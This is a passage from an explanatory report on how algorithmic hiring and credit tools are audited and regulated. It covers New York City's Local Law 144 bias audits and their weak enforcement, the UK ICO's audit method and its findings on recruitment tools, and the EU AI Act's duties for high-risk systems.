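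Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. They could omit the 0.79 in the first example, since the 17 women are 0.7% of the applicants. They would still have to justify the omission and publish the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio. The 2% limit is a poor way to deal with small samples, because it depends on a group's share of the data and not its size. An auditor with records on 100,000 applicants may exclude a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a reliable estimate. In the culture-fit example, which has 168 applicants, the auditor must include a group of four.

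The calculation excludes applicants who don't state their sex or race, and the department does not let auditors infer the missing details. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 people from group A and 45 of 90 from group B, a ratio of 1.00. Another 40 applicants didn't state their group, and the tool selected 20 of them. If those 20 all belonged to group A and the 20 it rejected all belonged to group B, the true rates would be 120 of 220 and 45 of 110, and the ratio would be 0.75. This is the worst case and may be unlikely, but the published figures can't rule it out. Gerchick and colleagues tested real audits for this problem and found that, after allowing for the missing data, the tools could often be violating the four-fifths rule.

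### Whose applicants the figures describe

Employers often rent these tools from suppliers, and the department lets several customers rely on one audit of their combined data. An employer that already uses the tool has to contribute its own records, but the customers needn't be hiring for similar jobs. If ten employers share a tool, each might have the same number of applicants, half of them men and half women. Nine employers select half of each sex, while the tenth selects half the men and a quarter of the women. The combined ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.95, and the tenth employer may publish that figure although its own ratio is 0.50.

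If there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data. The department hasn't defined statistical significance or set standards for test data, though the employer must explain where the data came from. Gerchick and colleagues list opaque combined data and problematic test data among the main faults of the audits they examined.

Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), note that the rules don't specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. An audit of the tool alone would miss any bias in how recruiters act on its recommendations. The rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

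### What the ratio can't measure

The impact ratio doesn't measure whether a tool is valid, meaning that it selects people who would do the job well. A program that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1.00 if enough people applied, but it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best candidates. Conversely, a lifting test for warehouse staff might select fewer women and still measure something the job requires. An auditor would need evidence about job performance to distinguish that test from an arbitrary one, but the city doesn't require any. It also doesn't require a comparison of error rates or any of the other fairness measures in the ICO's guidance.

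The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, not disability, age, religion or pregnancy. Software that marks down video interviews because of a speech impairment could therefore have perfect ratios. The duty to explain how to request an accommodation may help disabled applicants who realise that the tool could be a problem, but it does not produce public figures on how disabled applicants fare.

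Some auditors go further than the law requires, though employers can hire others who do only the legal minimum. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by audit practitioners, sets criteria for the impact ratios, the company's governance, and an assessment of the tool's risks. It argues that a purely mathematical view of bias is not enough to prevent discrimination.

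### How many employers published anything

Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as job seekers would. From 24 October to 9 November 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The employers were a random sample, and most had recently hired Cornell University graduates. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask about anything they had missed.

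Only 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit, and 13 (3%) had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. An outsider can't tell whether an employer without a posted audit is breaking the law, doesn't use such a tool, or uses one in a way that falls outside the law's definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. One reported that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

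The sample leans towards professional jobs for graduates, so the rates may differ for jobs in shops or warehouses. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer emailed afterwards. But an ordinary applicant is unlikely to do better, since the students were trained and motivated by extra credit and still found the search frustrating.

The published audits looked very favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors had used the 2% provision to omit 20% of the ratios, mostly those for indigenous groups. The tools may be even-handed, or employers with bad results may have kept them private. Local Law 144 sets a maximum fine of $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year. Publishing a ratio of 0.6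 could cost an employer more than that by helping rejected applicants to sue.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024, and the interviews support the second explanation. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the results. Some thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. The interviews can't establish how often clients withhold audits, because they record the impressions of people who sell audits, and not every firm with published audits agreed to take part. But they do show that selective publication happens, so the 386 ratios are a poor guide to hiring software in general.

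The interviewees also said it was very hard to get data from employers and suppliers, and they disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor. The city set no pass mark, but employers still used the four-fifths rule as one. Nine interviewees called the rule a flawed target that they had to address anyway because their clients needed it.

Gerchick and colleagues later compiled a much larger collection, finding 44 reports containing 116 audits by early November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies by revenue, though more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap does not measure non-compliance. The city keeps no public register of audits, and some employers overwrote old audits by posting new ones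 at the same web address. This makes it hard to tell whether any tool has become fairer since the law took effect.

### The Comptroller's audit of the enforcers

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that the Comptroller judged the enforcement system "ineffective".

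The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. In one case the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

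The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. A single company could account for more than one of these. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union already knew had published audits, so the review could not have caught an employer that had published nothing, which is probably the more serious breach.

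The Comptroller also found that the department made little use of its investigation workbook or of the technical experts at the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. The Comptroller concluded that the department could have looked for violations without a complaint but rarely did. Wright and colleagues had thought that it had no power to do so.

Vilda Vera Mayuga, the head of the department, had already told the city council in June 2025 that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law from the administration in office when it passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She favoured an "education-first approach". In its reply to the Comptroller, the department cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised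 clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, closer reviews of audits, and demonstrations of the tools. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

The refusals matter more than the promises, because handling complaints better won't uncover a tool that applicants don't know about. The department could ask large employers whether they use such software and how much weight they give it, which Wright and colleagues could not find out.

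### After the audit

New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* ordered a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools, including those covered by the audit law, affect employees. The annual bias audit was still compulsory in August 2026, when *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) compared it with newer state laws.

Illinois and Connecticut did not adopt New York City's compulsory audit. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for protected groups, but it does not require an independent test. Connecticut drew on the New York City law for rules that take effect in October 2027, keeping the notices but not the compulsory audits. Its courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they decide discrimination claims, which will give employers a reason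 to test their tools, though they will not have to publish the results.

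## How the UK data regulator audits AI, and what it found in recruitment, 2022–2024

The assurance department of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audits AI systems in the public and private sectors for compliance with data protection law. From August 2023 to May 2024, it audited companies that develop or sell recruitment tools. The ICO used its own staff for this work, whereas New York City left the examination of hiring software to private auditors.

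### Powers and targets

Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the ICO can audit an organisation with its consent (section 129) or issue an assessment notice, which obliges the organisation to let the regulator evaluate its compliance (section 146). In its guide for organisations facing an AI audit, the ICO explains that most of its audits are consensual, and that they are free.

The ICO chooses which organisations to audit based on risk. It looks at complaints, reported data breaches, press coverage, tips from whistleblowers and organisations' own data protection impact assessments (DPIAs). It also considers how many people a failure could affect and how badly. Organisations can volunteer, but the ICO also weighs the risks of their data use before accepting them. As in New York, applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they have never heard of. The ICO can get round this by choosing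 a whole sector to study, as it did with recruitment.

### Thirteen areas and 97 controls

The auditors and the organisation agree the scope at an introductory meeting, from a list of 13 areas. Safety is not among them, though security is. In August 2023 the ICO (2023) answered a freedom of information request by releasing the working paper that its auditors fill in, dated March 2022. The paper divides the 13 areas into 97 controls:

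| Area | Controls | Example of what the auditor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 8 | A record of every change to the system |
| Transparency | 4 | Tests of whether people understand the privacy notice |
| Lawful basis | 8 | Written reasons for each legal ground |
| Contracts and third parties | 15 | Proof that the buyer decided what accuracy it would accept before it bought |
| Data minimisation | 4 | Deletion of training data that no longer helps prediction |
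| Individual rights | 7 | Dummy requests that test how staff respond |
| Staff training | 10 | Training on bias for developers and human reviewers |
| Data protection risk management | 9 | A DPIA that staff update when the system changes |
| Security and integrity | 13 | Limits on repeated queries that could expose training data |
| Trade-offs | 4 | Senior approval of the chosen design, with reasons |
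| Statistical accuracy | 5 | A minimum success rate in the test plan |
| Discrimination and bias | 6 | Limits beyond which the organisation stops using the system |
| Human review | 4 | Deliberately misleading cases in which the reviewer should overrule the software |

The working paper is more specific than the published guidance in places. For human review, for example, the ICO wants an analysis of how long a meaningful review takes and evidence that reviewers' caseloads leave them that much time. An auditor could compare the two figures and find that reviewers could not possibly follow the policy. The organisation still sets its own minimum for accuracy. The paper suggests the organisation's test plans, results and charts as evidence, and none of the 97 controls requires the auditor to run the model on data that the ICO supplies.

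### From the first documents to the published summary

Before the audit dates, the organisation sends the auditors its policies, technical specifications, DPIAs, contracts and similar records. They then interview staff, remotely or on site, to a timetable that the organisation draws up in consultation with the auditors. They may also watch staff at work, analyse data and, "where appropriate", test controls. The working paper has separate columns for evidence from documents, interviews and testing, because the three may not match. For example, if a supplier's policy is to delete applicants' data after a year, the auditor can read the policy and ask an engineer whether the system follows it. But the auditor would have to look for records more than a year old to discover that the deletion program had stopped working.

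Auditors give each area in the scope one of four ratings: high, reasonable, limited or very limited assurance. "High" means that they found procedures in place that deliver compliance, with little to improve. "Very limited" means a substantial risk that the organisation will not comply, and a need for immediate action.

The dummy entries in the released spreadsheet suggest how it reaches a rating. It scores each control from 1 (green) to 4 (red), averages the scores for each area, and labels averages of both 1.5 and 2.2 "reasonable". A company could therefore score green on four of the five accuracy controls and red on testing before launch, average 1.6, and still be rated "reasonable" for accuracy. The Netherlands Court of Audit, by contrast, failed any algorithm with a high risk left on one main element. The ICO's auditors might override the average in such a case, and the missing test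 would still appear in their recommendations.

The audited organisation normally receives a draft report within 10 to 15 working days. The ICO's template, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Protection Audit Report*, sorts recommendations into four priority levels. Urgent recommendations address clear and immediate risks to the organisation's ability to comply with the law, and low-priority ones improve controls that already work. The organisation accepts, partly accepts or rejects each recommendation, and completes an action plan that sets out who will do the work, how and when. The ICO then issues the final report and publishes an executive summary, but not the detailed findings.

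Readers can't use the ratings to rank organisations, because the ICO tailors the scope and controls to each one. Its report template includes a warning against comparing reports. The ICO also cautions that an inspection of three to five days "cannot be deemed to be conclusive". That is a short time to examine a complex model, and the auditors may not specialise in such models. The ICO trains them in audit, and some hold or are working towards a qualification in auditing information security. It lists casework, policing, banking, IT services and financial audit among their backgrounds, but not statistics or data science.

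### The toolkit for self-assessment

The ICO can inspect only a few organisations a year, so it also publishes a spreadsheet, the *AI and data protection risk toolkit*, that any organisation can use to check itself. The toolkit is meant to help organisations reduce the risks their AI systems pose to people's rights. Halford (2022), in *The ICO launches an AI and data protection risk toolkit*, dates the first full version to May 2022, after two trial versions in 2021. The toolkit consists of statements of risk and, according to ITPro's *ICO launches AI risk assessment toolkit for businesses*, suggestions for good practice.

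The toolkit is a different document from the auditors' working paper. A company's staff fill it in, and no outsider checks their answers. EM Law (2022) points out that it is voluntary and doesn't replace a DPIA where the law requires one. The toolkit can prompt a small company to ask its supplier about error rates, but a completed copy is no better as evidence than the records behind it.

The ICO later included an AI toolkit as one of nine in a broader audit framework that organisations can use to assess themselves. Each toolkit comes with a tracker for the actions an organisation still has to take, according to the Scottish AI Playbook's *Data protection audit framework*. An outside auditor might find the tracker more useful than the self-assessment answers, because it shows which faults the organisation knew about and for how long.

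### Reports from an approved person

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the regulator another way to get a system examined. It can now require an organisation to commission a report from an outside expert, called an "approved person" in the Act. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026) brought the power into force on 5 February 2026.

Under section 98 of the Act (*Part 5 Data protection and privacy*), the regulator issues an assessment notice, which can set the report's contents, form and deadline. The organisation nominates an author. If the regulator finds the nominee unsuitable, it gives its reasons and appoints someone else. The organisation pays for the work and must give the author any help they reasonably need, and the regulator can fine it if it doesn't. Data Protection Report's *UK data protection reform* (2025) compares this to UK financial regulators'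 power to require a report from a "skilled person".

An approved person could bring expertise to these reports that a team of general auditors may lack, and might spend weeks on a model's training data at the organisation's expense. They would also be more independent than a New York bias auditor, because the regulator can reject the company's choice of person and set the questions. The government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* presents the reports as an aid to investigations. The power to require them belongs to the compulsory route, so it changes little for the consensual audits that make up most of the regulator's work, unless it makes organisations more willing to cooperate.

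### The recruitment audits

The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), published that November, combines the results of the audits that began in August 2023. All of them were consensual. They covered three kinds of tool:

- sourcing tools, which search databases of profiles for people who might suit a vacancy, or who might make a workforce more diverse
- screening tools, which score CVs and applications, or predict how interested a candidate is or how likely to succeed in the selection process
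- selection tools, which score games, psychometric tests and interview answers

The ICO left out tools that process biometric data, such as software that detects emotions in video interviews, because it was writing separate guidance on them. But it included software that predicts a candidate's personality type from language, tone and content in a video interview. It also left out generative AI, such as chatbots and programs that draft job adverts, so the audits don't cover the language models that many employers have since adopted.

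The auditors reviewed policies, interviewed privacy and technical staff, and read evidence such as design documents, system specifications and management information. They covered the same ten areas at every company to identify common themes. The ICO doesn't mention running the tools on test applications when it describes its method. The findings therefore show how suppliers tested their products, but provide little evidence of how many good candidates the products rejected.

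### Accuracy targets that suppliers set themselves

Most suppliers had tested accuracy before launch and repeated the tests afterwards. They measured precision, recall and the area under the curve, which is the probability that a tool scores a randomly chosen suitable candidate above a randomly chosen unsuitable one. This probability is 0.5 for a tool that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one.

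The suppliers tended to set their own targets, which varied widely. Some used only data points that correlated almost perfectly with the expected results, while others accepted slight correlations on the grounds that their tools gave only an indication. Even a high correlation shows only agreement with the results the supplier expected. One audited tool predicted whether a recruiter would move a candidate to the next stage, so a perfect score would mean that it reproduced recruiters' decisions exactly, including any prejudice in them.

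One supplier had launched its tool without a planned accuracy test, reasoning that it was "at least better than random". This is a very low standard. If 20 of 100 applicants are suitable and an employer interviews ten, random choice will find two suitable people on average. A tool that found three would be better than random, but the other seven interviews would still go to unsuitable people. Without a planned test, the supplier also had little evidence that its tool met even this standard.

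The ICO was lenient in this case because the tool produced only indicative grades in very limited areas, and recruiters received training that made this clear. They could also correct a grade, and the tool learned from the corrections. This safeguard works only if recruiters notice the errors, and the tool also learns from any mistaken corrections. The ICO said that "better than random" would usually not be enough to comply with the law if software made recruitment decisions without human intervention but, as in its guidance, it set no minimum accuracy.

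Suppliers generally kept their training data separate from their test data. The ICO found an exception at a company that searched a large database of profiles. The company had tried to divide the database into parts for training, testing and validation, but the auditors couldn't see how it kept them apart. A model can do well on records it has learned from and badly on new ones, so overlap between training and test data can hide errors until they affect real candidates. The company also divided the records at random without checking that each part represented the population, so it might have had too few people from a small group to test how well the tool worked for them.

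### Bias tests with guessed characteristics

Suppliers usually checked for bias by comparing selection rates between groups, and many used the American four-fifths rule as their minimum. The ICO reported this without objecting, but three barristers objected in Cloisters' *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO’s recent audit outcomes report* that UK law neither defines nor measures equality in this way. They added that an employer is liable for discrimination even if another company's tool causes it.

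Several suppliers did not know which groups their candidates belonged to, so they predicted gender and ethnicity, often from a person's name alone, and used the predictions to test for bias. They could do this only for gender, ethnicity and age, and only in broad categories such as "white", "black" and "Asian". They generally couldn't show that the predictions were accurate enough, and very few had properly assessed the risk that their tests would miss a real bias.

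To see how large this risk can be, suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and a tool shortlists 50% of group A and 35% of group B. The supplier guesses the group correctly for 80% of the applicants in each, and its errors are unrelated to who gets shortlisted. The applicants it labels "group A" then include 800 people from A and 200 from B, and those it labels "group B" include 200 from A and 800 from B.

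| | True groups | Groups guessed from names |
|---|---|---|
| Group A shortlisted | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 470 of 1,000 (47%) |
| Group B shortlisted | 350 of 1,000 (35%) | 380 of 1,000 (38%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule, but the supplier's test shows a pass because random errors in the guesses about which group people belong to mix the groups and make them look more alike. A larger sample doesn't fix this.

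The practice also caused legal problems. A guess about someone's ethnicity is still special category data. A company needs a lawful basis and a further condition to use it, and some suppliers had neither. Candidates often didn't know that the guesses existed, so they had little chance to correct them.

The ICO recommended asking people directly, through an optional survey after the recruitment process. One maker of game-based tests already did this and used the answers to make its training and test data representative. It then ran the tool on people who hadn't answered and compared the results. Surveys also leave gaps in the data, as New York's audits did, but the supplier can at least see how many people didn't answer.

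### Filters, databases and contracts

One company inferred gender and ethnicity from names and other profile details, and let recruiters use these guesses to filter people in or out of the list of suggested candidates. The ICO thought this unlikely to be fair or to have an appropriate lawful basis. The company had tested its search tool for accuracy but left bias testing to an outside organisation, which used only artificial data. A test of the ranking could in any case have found no bias even if a recruiter was using the filter to remove every woman from the results.

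The ICO's audits also found several other faults at sourcing companies. These companies typically collected profiles in bulk from networking sites and social media, or bought them from data vendors. In one case study, a company said it kept profiles for a year, but it restarted the year whenever new information arrived, so it kept most of them indefinitely. In another, a company did not tell people that it held their data, arguing that this would take disproportionate effort, although it had their names and email addresses. Many of the case studies describe the business in the same words, but the ICO reuses labels such as "Organisation A" for different companies, so readers can't tell how many of the faults belonged to one company.

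Many suppliers' legal position depended on whether they were controllers or processors, which only follow a customer's instructions. Several classified themselves correctly, but others called themselves processors when they were controllers, and so neglected duties they owed directly to candidates. One supplier had built its database and trained its search tool before it had any customers, yet its contracts named the customers as controllers. The ICO replied that recruiters can't be the controllers of processing that happened before they became customers.

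Candidates could be poorly informed even where both the recruiter and the supplier had a privacy policy. One supplier, which scored written interview answers, referred candidates to the recruiters' policies for details, but those policies referred them back to the supplier's. The contracts didn't specify who had to inform candidates, so nobody did so adequately.

Most suppliers had completed a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before they used their tools on personal data, but an auditor who checked only that a DPIA existed would have missed several problems. Some suppliers had written theirs just before the auditors came. A maker of game-based tests had left questions unfinished and had not reviewed its assessments since 2019, despite several significant changes to the tool. Almost no supplier had asked for the public's views.

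The suppliers told the ICO that their tools only supported human recruiters. The auditors could check that the tools' designs and training materials were consistent with this, but not how recruiters used the scores, because they were auditing suppliers. The ICO examined employers in its 2026 report. Barristers at Cloisters doubted that a human was always involved. A sourcing tool that suggests 50 people from a large database automatically passes over everyone else, without a recruiter seeing them. The barristers argued that this might, depending on the context, count as a solely automated decision under Article 22, a possibility the ICO had not addressed.

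### What the acceptance figures prove

The ICO issued 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The companies accepted 97% of the recommendations and partly accepted the other 3%. In feedback to the ICO, they gave the audits an average of 9.7 out of 10 for improving their understanding of privacy risks in their tools, and 9.0 for helping to reduce those risks.

A company that accepts a recommendation is promising to act. That promise is easy to make when the company has agreed to an audit, has just heard from its regulator that it may be breaking the law, and knows that the regulator can still use its enforcement powers. The percentage of recommendations accepted also doesn't show how much changed, because adding a date to a DPIA counts as much as removing a filter on ethnicity.

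The ICO's two accounts of its follow-up don't match. In its press statement, the ICO (2024) wrote that it had followed up with the organisations and confirmed that they had implemented its recommended actions. According to the full report, it followed up only with "certain organisations" that had significant outstanding risks or failings, and confirmed that they had done work "towards" implementing the recommendations. The report's more cautious account is the better guide, as one company quoted in the press statement was still "actively working" on its action plan.

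The feedback scores come from the audited companies and concern their own understanding. The ICO did not publish the number of replies. A supplier may well have learned a great deal from the auditors, as some of the comments suggest, without its tool becoming any fairer to applicants. The ICO published none of the before-and-after measurements it would have needed to show that the tools had become fairer, such as error rates, impact ratios based on characteristics that candidates had reported themselves, or the number of old profiles deleted.

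The audits also can't show how common any fault is across the industry, because the ICO did not name the companies or say how many there were, and a company with something to hide could have refused to take part. They are much better evidence that the faults exist, since companies that agreed to an audit are probably more careful than average, and the auditors still found unlawful practices among them.

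Requests for more detail have had little success. The ICO withheld part of the information when asked for the 42 advisory notes (ICO, *IC-343033-J1V7*, 2024), and again when asked about the recruitment audits and complaints under Article 22 (ICO, *IC-520660-G9P6*, 2026).

### The case for cooperation

The ICO defends its approach as a way to change companies' behaviour quickly. Ian Hulme, its director of assurance, said in the ICO's statement that the audits had "led to positive changes" by the suppliers, and urged other developers to prioritise the recommendations. The ICO regards audits as mainly educational and reserves enforcement for the rare cases when it finds serious breaches.

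Auditing companies with their consent has practical advantages. Companies that expect advice are more likely to show auditors their design documents and admit what they haven't tested. Barristers at Cloisters, who criticised parts of the regulator's report, thought it gave "unprecedented insight" into information that companies usually keep confidential. Most suppliers also trained a single model for all their customers, so one correction could help applicants to many employers. Formal investigations would probably have taken longer and covered fewer suppliers.

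The disadvantage is that a company can break the law, receive free advice and remain unnamed in the report. The ICO described some practices as likely to breach the UK GDPR, but its report mentions no fines or enforcement notices. Other suppliers may conclude that they can wait for an audit before fixing anything. Employers don't learn which products had the faults, although the ICO did publish questions for them to ask before buying.

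Cooperation would be easier to defend if the ICO published what each company had promised and whether it had followed through, even without naming the companies. The action plans already contain the deadlines and the people responsible, so the ICO could report how many urgent recommendations were still open a year later.

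## European Union rules that treat decision systems as products, 2024–2026

The European Union requires makers of lifts, toys and medical devices to show that their products meet legal requirements before selling them. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, extends this method to software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit. The ICO found faults in recruitment tools that were already on the market. Under the AI Act, the supplier must look for such faults before selling the tool, record what it finds, and sign a declaration that the tool complies.

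These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days before that date lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027. No supplier has yet been legally required to complete the process, so there are no results to compare with those from the Netherlands or New York.

### Which systems are high-risk

The Act bans a few practices, imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, and leaves most other software alone. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or if its use is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, gives credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples of high-risk uses. Annex III also lists tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits and tools that price life and health insurance.

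A supplier can treat a listed tool as not high-risk if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, such as converting CVs into a standard format. This exemption never covers tools that profile people by using personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work or their finances. Software that scores applicants is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision. But the Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. If most screening tools still work by keyword search, as the UK government reported in 2024, many of them could fall outside the Act, as they do under New York's law.

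The supplier decides for itself whether it qualifies for the exemption, but it must document its reasons and register the tool in a public EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the digital omnibus on AI, removed the summary of those reasons from the registration form. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but a rejected applicant will see only which exemption the supplier claimed.

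### A credit-scoring tool before sale

Under the Act, a company that builds a credit-scoring model and sells it to banks is a provider, and each bank that uses the model is a deployer. A bank that builds its own model is both, and has both sets of duties.

The provider has to run a risk management system for as long as the tool is in use. The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. For example, the tool might underrate reliable borrowers from a minority, or a bank might use a score designed for small loans to decide on mortgages. The provider must reduce each risk as far as is technically feasible and judge that the remaining risk is acceptable.

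Training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place where banks will use the tool, so Spanish repayment records might not be good enough for a tool sold in Finland. The provider has to examine the data for bias and take measures against any it finds.

Article 4a, which the omnibus added, lets a provider use real data on ethnicity or other sensitive characteristics to detect and correct bias, if artificial or anonymised data would not work. The provider therefore need not guess people's ethnicity from their names, as several of the suppliers the ICO audited did. The article also allows banks and employers to use such data, but doesn't oblige them to. Two of its safeguards may make later audits harder. The provider must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, so a later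 examiner can't repeat the test. The article also bars other parties from accessing the data. Read literally, this would exclude an independent auditor hired by the provider.

Before selling a tool, the provider must write technical documentation covering its design, data, tests and known limits, and keep it for ten years. The tool must also log events automatically while it runs. The Act specifies the minimum contents of these logs for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, but not for credit scoring, so a credit-scoring log might lack the detail needed to reconstruct a particular refusal. Logs must generally be kept for at least six months, so if a borrower complains after eight months, the log of her refusal may already have been deleted.

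The bank receives instructions describing the tool's purpose, accuracy and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. The provider must design the tool so that a person can interpret the score, disregard it or stop the system. The bank must assign this oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, caution that people often oversee algorithms poorly.

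### An accuracy duty without a number

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", along with robustness and cybersecurity. It sets no minimum, and a single one would make little sense because the article covers exam marking, credit scoring and border control, where mistakes have very different consequences. The provider has to choose its measures and thresholds before it tests the tool, and declare the tool's accuracy in the instructions. This is close to the ICO's approach, except that the provider's figure becomes a formal statement to its customers, which an authority can check.

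Suppose the provider decides that the tool may wrongly rate as bad risks no more than 15% of the people who would repay. It then tests the tool on 9,000 past borrowers who did repay:

| | Borrowers who repaid | Wrongly rated as bad risks | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group | 8,000 | 880 | 11% |
| Minority group | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,080 | 12% |

The tool passes, although reliable borrowers in the minority are nearly twice as likely to be rated as bad risks. The Act requires the provider to look for such a gap and take appropriate measures to reduce it, but sets no limit on how large a gap may remain.

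Teodorescu and colleagues criticise the Act for naming no measures of fairness, and argue that uncertainty about liability will deter investment. They want companies to publish yearly self-assessments on a common platform, with fairness figures for each protected group and a flag showing whether a standards board had audited them. A bank could then see the 20% before it bought the tool. But their own definition of "equalized odds" shows that such measures need careful drafting. It requires equal true positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. Within each group those two rates always add up to 100%, so the second condition adds nothing to the first. The usual definition compares true positive and false positive rates. If the tool above caught the same share of defaulters in both groups, it would satisfy their version and fail the usual one.

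### Who does the checking

The provider's last step before sale is the conformity assessment, which takes one of two forms. One is an internal check, which requires no outside review. The provider verifies its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed the tool, and will monitor it, as the documentation describes.

The alternative is an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for the work. The body examines the quality management system and the documentation. It can demand more evidence, access the data and run its own tests, and it issues a certificate if it is satisfied.

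The first of Annex III's eight points covers biometrics. Providers of systems under points 2 to 8, which include hiring, credit and benefits, use the internal check (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 43*). Providers of biometric systems can choose between the internal check and a notified body only if they have applied harmonised standards or specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, they must go to a notified body (SpringLex, *Article 43 Conformity assessment*, 2024).

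| Use of the system | Check before sale | Must the user assess fundamental rights? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | Provider's own | Yes |
| Pricing life or health insurance | Provider's own | Yes |
| A public authority's decisions on benefits | Provider's own | Yes |
| Hiring by a public body | Provider's own | Yes |
| Hiring by a private company | Provider's own | Only if the company provides public services |
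| Remote biometric identification | Notified body, unless the provider qualifies for its own check and chooses it | Yes, for public bodies and private providers of public services |
| Safety software in a medical device | Whatever medical device law requires | No |

Because few technical standards exist so far, the maker of a face recognition system must have it assessed by an outside examiner. The maker of the credit-scoring tool can assess its own system whether or not a standard exists. The Act's preamble explains that lawmakers limited the role of certifiers for "an initial phase" because certifiers had little experience of AI outside product safety. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other seven points.

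After its own check, the provider signs the declaration, attaches the CE mark and registers the tool in the EU database. It must then collect information on how the tool performs in use and report serious incidents, which include breaches of the law on fundamental rights. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If the tool keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented from the start don't count as substantial, so the provider could retrain the model every week under the original declaration.

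National market surveillance authorities enforce the duties. They can demand the documentation, test a tool, and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. Fines for breaching the duties for high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms.

### What the bank has to assess and explain

The provider can't know which applicants a bank will refuse, because the bank chooses the cut-off. The Act therefore requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, lists these deployers as public authorities and organisations that use the systems to evaluate creditworthiness or insurance prices.

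The bank must write the assessment before it first uses the tool. The assessment describes how and how often the bank will use the scores, who is likely to be affected, and what harm they could suffer. It also sets out who will oversee the tool, what the bank will do if something goes wrong, and how people can complain. The bank could record that a stricter cut-off would raise the 20% error rate for the minority, but it does not have to measure by how much. The bank sends the results to the market surveillance authority. Public authorities must also put a summary in the EU database, but private banks do not have to publish anything.

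Much of this overlaps with a data protection impact assessment, and the omnibus lets deployers refer to that document or reuse parts of it. This saves work, but a bank that mainly copies its data protection assessment may overlook harms other than those to privacy. The duty does not apply to most private employers, which is strange because much of the evidence of bias comes from hiring tools.

Deployers must also tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist a decision about them. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by such a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right to explanation that the Court of Justice found in the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, while Article 86 also covers a loan officer's refusal that relied on a system's score. Article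 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

It's unclear whether anyone can yet use the right to an explanation in Article 86. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, which sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. A bank that refuses a borrower today could argue that its tool is not yet legally high-risk.

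### Harmonised standards

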